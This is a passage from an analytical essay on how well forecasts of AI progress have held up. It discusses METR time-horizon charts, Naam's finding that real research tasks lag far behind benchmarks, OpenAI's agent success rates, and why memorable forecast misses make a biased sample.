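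The gap looked worse on the 80% time horizon. The scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 stood at 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. A version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, a few months later than the curve predicted. Some of this catching up may be due to METR's newer tasks, which give recent models longer horizons than the old tasks did. Mowshowitz thinks METR's November findings put AI's effect on research several months ahead of the scenario.

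So a forecast's grade depends heavily on when one checks it and which quantity one uses. Greenblatt's miss was also smaller in time than it looks. At a doubling time of 135 days, going from GPT-5's horizon to eight hours takes about eight months, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after GPT-5.

New models can also disappoint. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model in early December, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression, but a forecast of general ability would not have suggested the decline in usefulness.

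### Do real research tasks lag behind?

Naam argues that forecasters have been too optimistic for a more basic reason, which is that their charts measure the wrong thing. He finds a gap of more than thirty times between benchmark-based estimates and real research tasks, and he finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high. METR had warned that experts might do its tasks up to ten times as fast as the skilled generalists it timed, but that would explain only part of the difference.

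A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real tasks doubled every four months, as it does on benchmarks, it would reach today's extrapolated level in about 20 months, and Naam's finding would delay the forecasts without refuting them. But he also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening.

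The company's own figures leave a more favourable impression. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on 4–8 hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete at about this success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier work. Since agents completed nearly half of the 2–4 hour tasks, OpenAI's 50% horizon would be around two hours, many times the 16 minutes that Naam gets at 80%. The 80% figure is much lower because real work includes many short tasks that agents fail for odd reasons. But even two hours is far short of METR's working week, so Naam's central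 point still holds at the 50% threshold.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so no single horizon describes all three.

METR's November update covered this weakness more directly than its earlier charts did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In January, Witkin had objected in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard. METR itself had said that none of the tasks involve other agents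 and few penalize mistakes.

Supporters of the exponential charts reply that many separate measures show the same rapid growth. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who makes this argument, and answers it with Naam's chart. The supporters' argument would be stronger if the measures were more independent, but most of them use tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks on which companies can most easily apply RL.

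A better reply is that AI can speed up research a lot without finishing whole tasks alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration at the company came from AI assisting people. If an agent does most of a four-hour job and a person spends half an hour correcting it, OpenAI's measure might count the job as a failure, even though the person saved three and a half hours. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence against forecasts of fully automated research in the near future, but weaker evidence against forecasts of faster progress.

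### Why memorable surprises are a poor sample

We can't calculate a rate from these cases, because people don't choose at random which forecasts to discuss. A short account of Steinhardt's contest might mention MATH and leave out adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress was slower than expected, or the second year, when he was about right. Selective accounts like this could make even a perfect forecaster look bad. If someone makes 20 independent forecasts with correct probabilities, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will exceed her 95th percentile.

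Researchers also tend to build benchmarks that current models fail, so forecasts have more room to be too low than too high. The forecast of 12.7% on MATH could have been at most 12.7 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low. Companies add to this imbalance by announcing their most striking results, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The date of scoring also matters. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra scored her ten qualitative forecasts for the year five months early. News of AI proving dozens of theorems had convinced her that she was wrong to predict that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though on a closer look the case was ambiguous. A forecast that something won't happen by December can be proved wrong in July but not confirmed until December, so the errors found midyear will mostly be underestimates, even if forecasters err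 equally often in both directions.

Predicted jumps that never happen are easy to forget because there is no event to remember. Greenblatt's eight-hour forecast is on record because he wrote about it himself. The best way to avoid missing such forecasts is to fix a list of questions beforehand and score all of them. AI Digest did this with a survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses.

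A fixed list has the opposite fault of leaving out any ability that nobody thought to ask about. In December 2026, US security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in cryptography. The details were still unclear, but Mowshowitz responded by warning that AI will gain abilities people had not considered. If no contest had a question about such an advance, it will not count as a miss in anyone's record.
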